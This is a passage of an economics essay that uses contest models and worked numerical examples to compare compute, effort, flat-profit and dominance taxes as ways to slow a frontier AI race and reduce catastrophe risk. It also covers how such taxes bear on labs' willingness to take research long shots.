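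If a contract fixes the price of compute and the buyer owes the tax, the lab bears the tax instead of the seller until the contract ends. Sellers could also avoid bearing the tax if it covers only some buyers. Epoch AI estimates that leading AI developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. If only those developers were taxed, sellers would send chips to other customers instead of accepting a lower price. Racing labs would then have less compute even though the total stayed the same, so a narrow tax could slow the race sooner than a tax on every chip.

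### Labs with a fixed budget

The two taxes also differ in how they affect labs that can't spend as much as they would like. Suppose three labs would each choose to spend 200 on a prize of 900 but have only 90 each, so together they spend 270. With a 100% effort tax, the same money buys half as much, and racing effort falls to 135. A 100% compute tax cuts effective effort to 178. A 50% prize tax has no effect, because each lab would still choose to spend 100 and has only 90. The prize tax reduces effort only at rates above 55% (own arithmetic).

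The prize tax can still affect such labs through their investors. Suppose each lab raises its 90 by selling 30% of its expected winnings of 300. A 50% prize tax halves those winnings, so the same shares bring in only 45 and racing effort falls to 135, as under the effort tax (own arithmetic). This works only if investors know about the tax, believe it will be collected and have not yet handed over their money.

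Anthropic has already raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to the blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A new prize tax could not take back that money, though it could make Anthropic less keen to spend it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. But The Information, in an article about a panel of executives from cloud companies, reported that capital had become scarcer than compute. Both may be right, since a cloud company has to finance data centres years before the labs that rent them pay in full.

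Some investors also sell computing power to the labs they own stakes in, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). A prize tax would make their shares less valuable, but they would still earn money on the compute Anthropic buys, so they might cut their funding less than an ordinary shareholder would.

Long contracts weaken the effect of a compute tax on labs too. According to Reuters figures cited by IBTimes UK, Anthropic planned in September 2026 to spend at least $518 billion on computing and infrastructure over a decade. About 80% of that spending was under contracts that it could not cancel or that required payment even if it didn't use the capacity. If that compute were taxed, Anthropic couldn't save money by ordering less of it. A lab in this position with little spare cash would have to cut spending it had not yet committed,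 which could mean losing safety researchers as easily as those working on the next model.

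## Does taxing the prize make labs less willing to risk a catastrophe?

A prize tax makes labs more careful only if it reduces their gain from winning by a larger proportion than their loss from a catastrophe. In the earlier example of a lab that skips a round of tests, the tax worked because it reduced the prize but not the repair bill. A catastrophe that wipes out the industry also destroys the prize, so a tax reduces the loss along with the gain. A flat profit tax reduces both by the same proportion and can leave the risk unchanged. A dominance tax usually lowers the risk, and an effort tax lowers it if the effort is the source of the danger.

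### The gain and the loss can shrink together

Suppose two identical labs each choose how much danger to accept, for instance by skipping safety tests. Danger costs them nothing, and a lab's chance of winning is its share of the total danger, as in a Tullock contest. But everything the labs add also raises the risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If they choose $d_1$ and $d_2$, they avoid the catastrophe with probability $e^{-(d_1+d_2)}$. Winning pays $W$ and losing pays $L$, so the first lab expects

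$$e^{-(d_1+d_2)}\left[L + \frac{d_1}{d_1+d_2}(W-L)\right]$$

When both labs choose $d$, a little more danger improves a lab's odds at a rate of $1/(4d)$, which is worth $(W-L)/(4d)$. It also puts at risk what the lab expects to earn if nothing goes wrong, which is the average of $W$ and $L$. The lab stops adding danger when the two are equal:

$$\frac{W-L}{4d} = \frac{W+L}{2}$$

Total danger, $2d$, is therefore $(W-L)/(W+L)$, and the probability of a catastrophe is

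$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{W-L}{W+L}\right)$$

If winning pays 100 and losing pays 25, the probability is 45% (own arithmetic).

A 50% flat profit tax leaves the risk of catastrophe at 45%. The tax halves the 75 that a lab gains by winning rather than losing, but it also halves the 62.5 that the lab expects to earn if there is no catastrophe. A lab earns nothing in a catastrophe, with or without the tax. Because the tax multiplies every payoff by the same number, a lab ranks its options in the same order as before, whatever the formula for danger.

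A 50% dominance tax takes 37.5 from the winner and nothing from the loser. This halves the gap between their payoffs but lowers the average payoff by only 30%, from 62.5 to 43.75. Labs have less to gain from taking risks relative to what they could lose, so the probability of a catastrophe falls to 35% (own arithmetic).

If losers get nothing, the probability is 63% at every tax rate below 100%. All a lab can lose in the catastrophe is then its chance at the prize, so the dominance tax is the same as the flat tax. This is a problem for taxing the prize, because a pure winner-take-all race is the most dangerous race in the example.

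Paying the loser works better than taxing the winner. If the government paid the loser 37.5, the gap between winning and losing would be the same as under the dominance tax, but the probability of a catastrophe would fall to 21% because both labs would have more to lose. The two policies have the same effect on racing effort, which depends only on the gap.

The government could also split the revenue from either 50% tax equally between the labs. The winner would end up with 81.25 and the loser with 43.75, and the probability of a catastrophe would fall to 26%. Each lab's expected payoff would rise from 34 to 46, because the labs would be less likely to lose everything (own arithmetic). So a flat tax leaves recklessness unchanged only if labs get no benefit from how the government spends the money.

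### When labs have something else to lose

The owners of a lab presumably care about more than its profits. Suppose a catastrophe also costs each lab 50 in things that the tax doesn't touch, such as its owners' other property or their own safety. Total danger becomes

$$\frac{W-L}{W+L+2\times 50}$$

A flat tax makes the prize smaller but leaves the 50 alone, so it now makes labs more careful. The probabilities of a catastrophe are as follows (own arithmetic):

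| | No tax | Flat profit tax of 50% | Dominance tax of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loser earns 25 | 45% | 45% | 35% |
| Loser earns nothing | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Loser earns 25, personal loss of 50 | 28% | 21% | 18% |
| Loser earns nothing, personal loss of 50 | 39% | 28% | 28% |

If the personal loss were 500 instead of 50 and the loser earned 25, the probability would be 6.4% without a tax and 3.5% with a 50% flat tax (own arithmetic). The larger the personal loss, the closer the flat tax comes to halving the risk, although there is less risk to reduce. A flat tax should therefore cut the risk by a larger proportion if AI developers fear a catastrophe than if they see only a commercial risk.

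### If a rival will take the risk anyway

Fear of a catastrophe restrains a lab only if its own caution makes the catastrophe less likely. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which it doesn't. Two rivals each decide whether to deploy a powerful system first. Deployment costs $I$, the system is safe with probability $q$, and an unsafe system costs both rivals $D$, whoever deployed it. The payoffs from leading and following are

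$$\text{lead: } qW - (1-q)D - I \qquad\qquad \text{follow: } qL - (1-q)D$$

The $D$ term is the same in both, so it doesn't affect the comparison. A player prefers to lead whenever $q(W-L)$ is greater than $I$, however bad the catastrophe would be.

In an example with the same prizes of 100 and 25, the system has an even chance of being safe, deployment costs 20, and a catastrophe costs each lab 200. A lab that leads expects to lose 70 and a lab that follows expects to lose 87.5, so both would rather lead (own arithmetic). Tan calls this the suicide region, the conditions under which players deploy even though they expect to be worse off than if nobody did. The region gets larger as $D$ grows.

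A tax can still help here by making the lab wait. A 50% flat tax or a 50% dominance tax lowers $q(W-L)$ from 37.5 to 18.75, below the deployment cost of 20. A 100% effort tax that applies to deployment raises that cost to 40, above 37.5. If the lab can deduct the deployment cost immediately and in full, the flat tax has no effect (own arithmetic). The taxes thus affect the timing of deployment much as they affect racing effort. In Tan's model, waiting makes deployment safer because labs use the time for safety research.

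Tan recommends two other policies. One is a private liability for the lab that deploys an unsafe system. Only that lab bears it, so it doesn't drop out of the lab's comparison between deploying and waiting. In the example, a liability of more than 35 would make the lab wait (own arithmetic). Since nobody may be left to collect damages after a catastrophe, the lab would post a deposit beforehand and lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. If losers get nothing, the liability must be $2D$ to make the labs wait as long as society would want, and Tan accepts that no company or country could post that much.

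The other is to share the prize with the loser. For labs to wait as long as society would want, the loser's share of the total has to be

$$\frac{(1-q)D}{I+2(1-q)D}$$

In the example, this share is 45% (own arithmetic). It approaches half as the catastrophe gets worse, so modest sharing would not be enough if $D$ is very large.

Fear of a catastrophe can even make labs harder to restrain. If a lab believes its system would be safer than its rival's, it has an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. Suppose each lab puts its own chance of building a safe system at 50% and its rival's at 40%. With $D$ at 200, leading is worth an extra 20 to each lab, which equals the deployment cost. If $D$ were any higher, both labs would want to deploy first even if the government took the entire prize (own arithmetic).

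Tan's assumptions and those of the first example lead to opposite conclusions about fear. In the first example, each lab's danger adds to the total, so a lab that holds back reduces the risk. In Tan's model, if a lab holds back, another lab takes the same risk instead. The short leads at the top of the AI rankings might persuade a lab that a rival would soon deploy something similar, but the lab can't infer from them how careful that rival would be.

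### When an effort tax makes racing safer

An effort tax doesn't change how much danger labs accept if danger doesn't depend on how much they spend. Suppose the two labs in the first example also choose their racing effort. A lab's strength is its effort multiplied by its danger, and its chance of winning is its share of total strength. A 100% effort tax then halves effort but leaves the probability of a catastrophe at 45%.

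Now suppose instead that the danger comes from compute, because larger models are more dangerous. With total compute of $X$, the labs avoid a catastrophe with probability $e^{-0.01X}$, and each lab's chance of winning is its share of compute. The taxes then have the following effects (own arithmetic):

| | No tax | Effort tax of 100% | Flat profit tax of 50% | Dominance tax of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
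| Separate danger: total effort | 20.6 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 12.2 |
| Separate danger: risk of catastrophe | 45% | 45% | 45% | 35% |
| Danger from compute: total effort | 20.3 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 12.0 |
| Danger from compute: risk of catastrophe | 18% | 12% | 12% | 11% |

The flat tax lowers the risk in the last row even though the labs have no personal losses. In this row, labs have to buy more compute to take more risk, and the tax reduces the reward without reducing the cost of that compute. If labs could deduct that cost immediately and in full, the flat tax would change neither effort nor risk.

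When danger is separate, the dominance tax reduces effort slightly less than the other two taxes. Labs are more likely to survive under this tax, so the remaining prize is worth more to them and they race harder for it. A government would then have to choose between somewhat less racing and somewhat less recklessness.

Safety work also uses compute, so an effort tax can make a race both slower and more dangerous, as in the model by Jensen and colleagues. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on risk depends on the size of the market. Extra resources raise the risk on one side of a critical market size and lower it on the other. In markets below that size, firms expect to profit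 from reaching AGI, while in larger markets they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. An effort tax that left firms with fewer resources would therefore delay AGI in either case, but would make it safer in only one.

### How far ahead must a leader be to afford safety?

A race can also be dangerous because the leader fears being overtaken, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model, which Naudé and Dimitri also started from. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate this model and use it to study a pledge by AI companies to give away a significant share of any extremely large profits.

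Each lab has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system doesn't cause a disaster. Safety slows a lab down, so the lab with the highest capability minus safety wins. How much safety labs give up depends on their enmity, $e$, which measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. At an enmity of 1, a lab would be just as badly off if its rival won as if disaster struck. At 0, it wouldn't mind who won. If all that matters to labs is money, then

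$$e = 1 - \frac{L}{W}$$

Suppose the leader's capability exceeds its rival's by $\Delta$ and the leader chooses a safety level of $s$. To win, the rival has to cut its safety to just under $s-\Delta$, and its expected payoff is then just under $s-\Delta$ times the winner's payoff. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is $(1-e)s$. The rival accepts defeat as long as $s$ is no higher than $\Delta/e$, so $\Delta/e$ is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving its rival a reason to cut safety. If $\Delta$ is larger than $e$, the leader can choose full safety.

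With prizes of 100 and 25, enmity is 0.75. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can then afford a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% risk of disaster. A flat tax doesn't help, because it shrinks the rival's payoffs from fighting on and from accepting defeat in the same proportion. A 50% dominance tax reduces the winner's 100 to 62.5, which lowers enmity to 0.6 and raises the leader's safety to 0.5. In general, a dominance tax at rate $t$ reduces enmity from $e$ to

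$$\frac{(1-t)e}{1-te}$$

If each lab's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the 50% dominance tax lowers the average risk of disaster from 56% to 48%. If losers get nothing, enmity is 1 with or without the tax (own arithmetic).

Bova and colleagues' pledge, called a windfall clause, takes a share $\tau$ of the prize from the winner and donates it to good causes. Its effect on safety depends on how much the labs value those causes. Write $w$ for how bad a donation is in a lab's eyes, on the same scale as enmity, so that 0 means it is worth as much as keeping the money and 1 means it is no better than a disaster. The clause multiplies enmity by

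$$\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau w}$$

When $w$ is 1, this is always 1. Like a flat tax, donating half the prize to causes the labs think worthless has no effect on their caution. If the labs value the donations as much as a rival's victory, the clause works exactly like a dominance tax at the same rate. If they value the donations as much as their own profits, giving away half the prize halves enmity to 0.375, and the average risk of disaster falls to 33% (own arithmetic). The same would apply to a tax whose revenue paid for something the labs wanted.

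Labs may even prefer such a clause to an untaxed race. Consider the leader with a safety level of 0.4, and suppose it values donated money half as much as money it keeps. If every lab pledged 75% of the prize, the leader could adopt full safety, and its expected payoff would rise from 40% of the prize to 62.5% (own arithmetic). Bova and colleagues prove that if any pledge can benefit the leader, the best one for it is the smallest that makes full safety possible.

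They also find that labs are willing to join on worse terms when the race is more dangerous. In a fairly ordinary race between two labs with an enmity of 0.5, both would pledge the whole prize if $w$ were at most about 0.4. Labs would accept a higher $w$ if there were more labs or more enmity. These results assume that the clause takes effect only if every lab joins, and that the winner then pays.

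### How much delay will a lab accept?

Moving fast can also be reckless, because a slower lab has more time for safety research before its models become dangerous. Li Gan's paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three labs during a takeoff, the period between AI that can automate coding and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab always uses 5% of its compute for safety, chooses what share to use for making its models more capable, and serves customers with the rest.

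The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe threatens, added up over the whole takeoff. The paper asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the hazard before a lab accepted it, and calls the answer the lab's hurdle:

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

$N$ is the number of labs and $r$ is the monthly discount rate, the cost of waiting. The cost is multiplied by $N$ because each lab adds to a hazard that all of them share and counts only its own part of the damage. The second term comes from the contest. $\kappa$ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and $N-1$ is the number of rivals it can take the prize from. $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the industry would be worth after a successful takeoff. If every lab is worth $B$ and the winner also receives a prize of $\Pi$, then

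$$\pi = \frac{\Pi}{\Pi+NB}$$

With two labs, this equals $(W-L)/(W+L)$, the expression that determined total danger in the first example (own arithmetic).

In the paper's main scenario, the prize is three times as large as $B$, so $\pi$ is 0.50. The loss from waiting is 0.25% a month, and $\kappa$ is 7.5%. The hurdle is 8.3%, and 7.5 percentage points of that come from the contest. The labs put 50% of their compute into capability research and finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe.

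The paper does not model a tax, but its results for a smaller prize can be used to estimate the effect of one. A two-thirds tax on the prize alone would reduce it from $3B$ to $B$ and $\pi$ from 0.50 to 0.25. The hurdle would fall to 4.5% and research to 8.4% of compute, the takeoff would last about 29 months, and the risk of catastrophe would drop to 49%. A tax that took two thirds of both the prize and $B$ would leave $\pi$ at 0.50 and change nothing.

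Taxing away the entire prize would lower the hurdle to $Nr$, or 0.75%. Research would fall to 0.33% of compute and the risk to 12% (own arithmetic, from the paper's results for a race that doesn't reward speed). If a common rule set the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff, the risk would be 6%. It is higher under the tax because, even without a prize, each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates.

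These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose $\kappa$ so that labs would spend half their compute on research. In a second version, the risk at full speed is 25%, and taxing away the whole prize would lower it to about 10% (own arithmetic). If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, what labs lose by waiting is enough by itself to push research above half of compute, so the prize can't explain that much racing in the model. The same is true if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. A short takeoff packs the same total risk into fewer months, so each month at a given level of capability is more dangerous and a lab avoids more danger by speeding up.

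Two omissions matter more for comparing taxes. The only thing research uses up in the model is compute, and labs earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, so the model can't be used to calculate the effect of an effort tax. Labs also can't respond to a tax by cutting safety research, because the model fixes its share. The estimate for the prize tax therefore covers danger from speed but not from skipped safety work.

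A prize tax might also lower the risk by keeping labs out of the race. If each lab's $B$ and the size of the prize stay the same, the hurdle rises from 5.0% with two labs to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and 81%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that splitting the industry's resources among more firms makes AGI more dangerous, because the firms shift resources from safety to speed. An effort tax that exempted the fixed costs of entry would not have this advantage, because it would leave the number of labs unchanged.

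However, taxing only one lab would achieve little. If one of Gan's three labs slowed to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals would cut research only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the risk would still be 57%.

### Why a progressive tax stops the race earlier

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race that may never reach a finish line, in which two firms earn profits throughout and decide when to stop advancing. Each advance raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's, but could end both firms' profits for good. Stopping is permanent and ends the danger, while the firms keep earning money from what they have built.

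A firm deciding whether to advance alone compares the percentage increase in its profits with the risk of catastrophe. If one more step would raise all its future profits by 3% but carried a 4% chance of losing them, it would stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will have stopped by the time the risk of advancing alone outweighs the gain for two equally advanced firms.

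A flat tax takes the same percentage of profits before and after the step, so after-tax profits still grow by 3% and the firms stop at the same point. For any other tax on profits, the growth rate after tax is the rate before tax multiplied by

$$\frac{1-m}{1-a}$$

Here $a$ is the average tax rate on the firm's profits and $m$ is the marginal rate, the rate on the next dollar. A progressive tax has a higher marginal than average rate, so it slows the growth of after-tax profits and makes firms stop earlier. A fixed annual fee has the opposite effect because its marginal rate is zero. A fee that took a quarter of a firm's current profits would raise the growth rate of its after-tax profits by a third (own arithmetic), and the firm would race for longer.

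A dominance tax is progressive. In the example with prizes of 100 and 25, the winner pays 37.5% of its earnings on average and 50% of the next dollar, so its after-tax earnings grow at 0.8 times the pre-tax rate. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms compete for shares of a growing market while the hazard increases. With no tax, the risk of disaster before both firms stop can reach 78%. A tax that always multiplied the growth rate of earnings by 0.8 would lower this maximum to 67%, while a flat tax would leave it at 78% (own arithmetic).

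All of this depends on firms being able to see each other stop. If that takes too long, a firm that stops first falls behind before its rival reacts. There can then be an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain.

In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can pause and start again, and safety improves at a steady pace in the meantime. Only a frontier that has moved ahead of safety is dangerous. The firms can race, or they can keep the frontier level with safety. If the hazard beyond that level is constant, both are better off keeping pace with safety when the hazard is at least

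$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

where $g$ is the speed of safety progress relative to the fastest possible development, and $\alpha-\beta$ is how fast profits grow when both firms advance together. If safety progresses at half the maximum speed and profits grow by 8%, the threshold is 4%. A flat tax leaves it there, while a progressive tax that multiplied the growth rate by 0.8 would lower it to 3.2% (own arithmetic). Restraint would then be better for the firms at lower levels of risk, though they might still end up racing, because for intermediate hazards both racing and restraint are equilibria.

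The firms in this model lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also took losses to society into account. A flat tax could then help as well, since it would reduce the profits from racing but not the losses to society.

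## Does either tax discourage long-shot research bets?

An effort tax and a flat prize tax usually leave a lab as willing as before to bet on a long shot, a research project that will probably fail but would be very valuable if it worked. A prize tax whose rate rises with profits discourages long shots, including some that are worth taking. Unlike a shared catastrophe, a failed long shot mostly wastes the lab's own time and money.

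### Why contests reward gambling

When only the best result pays, a narrow loss earns no more than a wide one, so a lab that is behind has little to lose by choosing a project with a wide range of possible results. Suppose the leader's next model will score 100 on the test that customers care about. A rival whose project would score between 85 and 95 cannot win. If it switches to a project that is equally likely to score anything from 40 to 120, its average score falls from 90 to 80, but it wins a quarter of the time (own arithmetic).

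Cabral and Anderson, in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, model a continuing race in which players can change how much their relative position varies but not its average. Patient players play it safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. The top AI labs are seldom far apart, so the incentive to take risks is probably stronger for lower-ranked labs.

The trailing lab also gains by doing something different from the leader. Suppose the best approach to a problem works 60% of the time and another works 30% of the time, independently of the first. If the trailing lab copies the leader, both succeed or fail together and the leader stays ahead. If it tries the other approach, it overtakes whenever that approach works and the leader's doesn't, which happens 12% of the time (own arithmetic). Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*,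 finds that trailing players in equilibrium choose a less promising approach to differ from the leader, and that leaders therefore tend to pull further ahead. The rest of society may still benefit, since the chance that at least one lab succeeds rises from 60% to 72%.

Evenly matched labs can also gamble too much. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) study two firms whose research serves the same purpose, so society uses only the better result. The winner receives the full value of its result and the loser receives nothing. In their example, one firm's result will be worth between 4 and 5, and the other firm can choose either a project with the same range or one worth between 3 and 6. All values within each range are equally likely.

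If the second firm chooses the wider range, its chance of winning stays at 50%, but its wins are worth more. Its expected prize rises by 0.28, from 2.33 to 2.61, while its rival's falls by 0.06, so society gains only 0.22. If the wider project costs 0.25 more, the firm still chooses it, even though society loses. A 20% tax on the gross prize or a 25% effort tax would make the firm choose the wider project only when society's gain exceeds the extra cost (own arithmetic). Both taxes therefore discourage a gamble that costs extra money, and at matching rates they discourage it equally.

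Dasgupta and Maskin's proof that firms take too much risk applies only when very good results are reasonably common, meaning that the likelihood of a result falls by less than 1% when its value rises by 1%. Start-up payoffs are far more lopsided. Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues (2025), in *Dilution vs. Risk Taking*, collected data on almost 250,000 founders of American companies backed by venture capital, and found that 88% of them received nothing when their company was sold, listed or closed. The top 1% received 79% of the total. At the top of the distribution, the likelihood of a payoff falls by about 2.1% for each 1% increase in its size (own arithmetic).

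If AI research pays off in a similar way, the proof doesn't apply, and labs might take too few long shots instead of too many. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, also find that the gap between the risks firms choose and the risks best for society depends on how skewed the possible results are.

### When pay depends only on rank

Suppose three labs compete, and one of them must choose between two projects that cost the same. The cautious project gives it a 10% chance of coming first, an 80% chance of coming second and a 10% chance of coming last. With the gamble, the chances are 25%, 25% and 50%. If its rivals don't change their plans, its expected payoffs are as follows (own arithmetic):

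| | Cautious project | Gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner earns 900, others nothing | 90 | 225 | Gamble |
| Same, with a 50% prize tax | 45 | 112.5 | Gamble |
| Runner-up also earns 200 | 250 | 275 | Gamble |
| Same, with a 50% flat profit tax | 125 | 137.5 | Gamble |
| Same, with a 50% dominance tax | 215 | 187.5 | Cautious project |
| Runner-up earns 300 | 330 | 300 | Cautious project |
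| Runner-up earns nothing, last place pays a penalty of 400 | 50 | 25 | Cautious project |

A flat tax halves both projects' payoffs, and an effort tax subtracts the same amount from each because the projects cost the same, so neither tax changes which payoff is larger. The lab becomes more careful only when second place is worth enough relative to first, or when last place is bad enough. The dominance tax here falls on what the winner earns above the runner-up's 200. It works by reducing the value of first place without changing the value of second, so it would have no effect if the runner-up earned nothing.

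Most theoretical studies of contests look at only effort or only risk-taking, according to *Grind or Gamble?*, an experimental study of both. *Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks* (Gilpatric, 2009) models contestants who choose both. Winner-take-all prizes lead them to spend resources on risk that the organiser doesn't want, and adding a penalty for last place lets the organiser control effort and risk separately. With only two contestants, the loser is always last, so a penalty would widen the gap between winning and losing exactly as a larger prize does.

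A penalty also gives labs another reason to work hard, so a government that wants less racing and less gambling would probably prefer to raise the reward for second place.

Discouraging long-shot bets may lead labs to work harder, which would speed up the race. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide 2002), contestants who choose both their effort and their risk take too much risk and make little effort. When results vary widely, luck mostly decides who wins, so working harder does little to improve a contestant's chances. Hvide shows that giving the top prize to the most moderate performance can lead to low risk and high effort instead. An employer might welcome that, but the extra effort would work against a government trying to slow an AI race.

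### When a bigger success earns more

In practice a breakthrough can earn far more than a narrow win, and a tax can treat the two differently. Suppose a lab chooses between a project that earns a sure 60 and one with a 10% chance of earning 700. Both use compute worth 20. The expected amounts, before the lab pays for the compute itself, are (own arithmetic):

| | Sure project | Long shot | Lab's choice |
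|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 60 | 70 | Long shot |
| Flat profit tax of 50% | 30 | 35 | Long shot |
| 50% tax on profits above 100 | 60 | 40 | Sure project |
| Effort tax of 100% | 40 | 50 | Long shot |

A 50% tax on profits above 100 takes nothing from the sure project, but it takes 300 of the 700 that the long shot earns if it succeeds. Even a 17% rate would be enough to make the lab choose the sure project instead. If a losing lab would earn 100, this tax is the same as a dominance tax.

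The result depends on what else the lab earns. A company that already makes more than 100 from other products would pay 50% on anything either project added. It would keep 30 from the sure project or an average of 35 from the long shot, so it would choose the long shot (own arithmetic). A progressive tax with a fixed threshold could therefore make a small lab cautious without changing the choice of a large, profitable rival.

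An effort tax changes the lab's choice only if the two projects use different amounts of what is taxed. The long shot is worth 10 more than the sure project, so the lab would give it up if choosing it raised the tax bill by more than 10. But a compute tax may more often favour the long shot than discourage it, for example when the sure project is a larger version of an existing model and the long shot is a new idea that the lab can test on a few chips.

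### Cautious labs and tax refunds

These examples assume that labs care only about their average payoff. A lab that dislikes risk may gamble more under a flat tax, because the government takes part of the risk along with part of the gain.

Domar and Musgrave (1944), in *Proportional Income Taxation and Risk-Taking*, distinguish an investment's total risk from the private risk that the investor bears after tax. Suppose an investor puts 100 into a venture that is equally likely to gain 40 or lose 20. Under a 50% tax that also refunds 50% of losses, the investor gains 20 or loses 10. Investing 200 instead restores the original gain of 40 or loss of 20 after tax, but doubles the total risk (own arithmetic). Hlouskova and Tsigaris (2021), in *Capital income taxation under full loss offset provisions*, explain that a risk-averse investor will increase the investment by exactly this much if changes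 in wealth don't affect their appetite for risk.

Without refunds, the same tax makes the venture unattractive. An investment of 100 would gain 20 or lose 20, so its average return would fall from 10 to zero (own arithmetic).

A flat tax can also push a cautious lab from a sure project to a long shot. Suppose a lab values a 10% chance of 700 the same as a certain 58, and its caution doesn't depend on its wealth. Without a tax, it prefers a sure project that pays 60. A 50% flat tax reduces that payoff to 30 and turns the long shot into a 10% chance of 350. The lab values that chance at about 32, more than half of 58, because risk matters less to it when the possible gain is smaller, so it now takes the long shot (own arithmetic).

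When a failed project produces an actual loss, tax refunds for losses matter, as they did for racing effort. An ordinary profit tax therefore discourages long shots more in a loss-making lab than in an established company that can deduct a failed project immediately.

Azevedo and colleagues model a tax on start-ups' gains each year as the companies rise in value, instead of when founders sell their shares. They estimate that this would increase the number of people who become founders by 12% if the government fully refunded earlier taxes when a company lost value, but reduce it by 38% if founders could only carry losses forward.

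The difference arises because few founders are rich enough to ignore the risk. The average payoff is equivalent to about $350,000 a year after tax, but a moderately risk-averse person in the model values the prospect at only 8.1% of that. Refunds appeal to such people even though the yearly tax lowers the average payoff. A founder who cared only about the average would always prefer to pay later. A large AI developer with many shareholders is probably closer to this case, so the insurance effect of refunds may be weaker for it than for a start-up.

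### Long shots worth taking

A progressive tax takes a larger share of a big success than of a modest one, so it lowers the average return to risky projects relative to safe ones. This does harm when the risky project is the better one. In the example with the sure 60, the tax on profits above 100 leads the lab to give up a project worth 70 on average. Society loses 10 on average, and the government collects nothing because the sure project earns too little to be taxed. But if 200 of the 700 came from customers who would otherwise have bought an equally good model from a rival, the long shot would add only 50 to the economy on average, and the tax would lead the lab to the better project. If a success also gave the public 300 in benefits that the lab couldn't charge for, the long shot would be worth 80 and the tax would do harm again (own arithmetic). The tax authority couldn't tell these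 three cases apart from the lab's earnings, because a success would earn 700 in each.

Campello and Junqueira (2026), in *Tax Incentives and Venture Capital Risk-Taking*, offer some evidence of what might be lost under such a tax. They used two decades of data on 158,000 investor-firm pairs to examine an American programme that lowers capital gains tax on investments in small companies. Where the tax break applied, venture capitalists invested in riskier start-ups, at earlier stages. These companies were more likely to fail, but also more likely to reach valuations above a billion dollars. Investment also moved towards industries that produced more influential patents.

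Comparable investors who used their own money didn't respond this way. Venture capitalists invest mostly other people's money and receive a share of the gains, so they lose less from a failure than they gain from a success. AI executives with stock options are in a similar position, and a tax that falls mainly on very large gains might make them more cautious even if refunds to the company did not.

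## What if the prize is power, or the winner cannot be made to pay?

A prize tax slows a race only if labs are racing for money and expect the winner to pay the tax. If they want power, or if the winner will be too strong to tax, an effort tax works better because the government collects it before anyone has won. An effort tax fails when a state will pay any amount for its lab to win. Labs can also promise in advance to give away part of the prize, but the promises AI companies have made so far would probably do little to slow them.

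### The part of the prize that no government can tax

A winning lab may gain military advantage, control over how other people use AI, or the prestige of having come first. Suppose three labs compete for a prize of 900, made up of 600 in money and 300 in things like these. The taxes then compare as follows (own arithmetic):

| | Prize after tax | Total racing effort |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 900 | 600 |
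| Tax of 50% on the money | 600 | 400 |
| Tax of 100% on the money | 300 | 200 |
| Effort tax of 100% | 900 | 300 |

Write $M$ for the money and $U$ for the untaxable part. With a tax at rate $t$ on the money, total effort in a Tullock contest between $n$ identical labs is

$$X = \frac{n-1}{n}\left[U + (1-t)M\right]$$

A prize tax therefore can't reduce effort by more than money's share of the prize, which is two thirds here. It needs a rate of 75%, instead of 50%, to match the 100% effort tax. Even a 100% prize tax only matches an effort tax of 200%, so no prize tax can match a higher one (own arithmetic).

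Nobody knows how large the untaxable part of the prize is in AI. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, Trump defended America's lead by saying "Whoever wins AI wins", so he presumably has more than profits in mind. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. The pledge could mean money matters little to them, but they may still care how much they can give away, which a prize tax would also reduce.

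An effort tax has the opposite limit, because it slows only labs that care about the cost. If a government refunds the tax to its own lab, that lab behaves like the untaxed lab in the earlier three-lab race, which raised its effort from 200 to 216 while its rivals slowed down. If every government does this, total effort returns to 600.

Suppose one state will spend 400 on its lab whatever happens. A 100% effort tax cuts the effort of the two private labs from 153 to 16 each and raises the state lab's chance of winning from 57% to 92% (own arithmetic). Neither an effort tax nor a prize tax would restrain the state lab. Only a shortage of something money can't buy, or an agreement between governments, would.

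### The chance of collecting the tax

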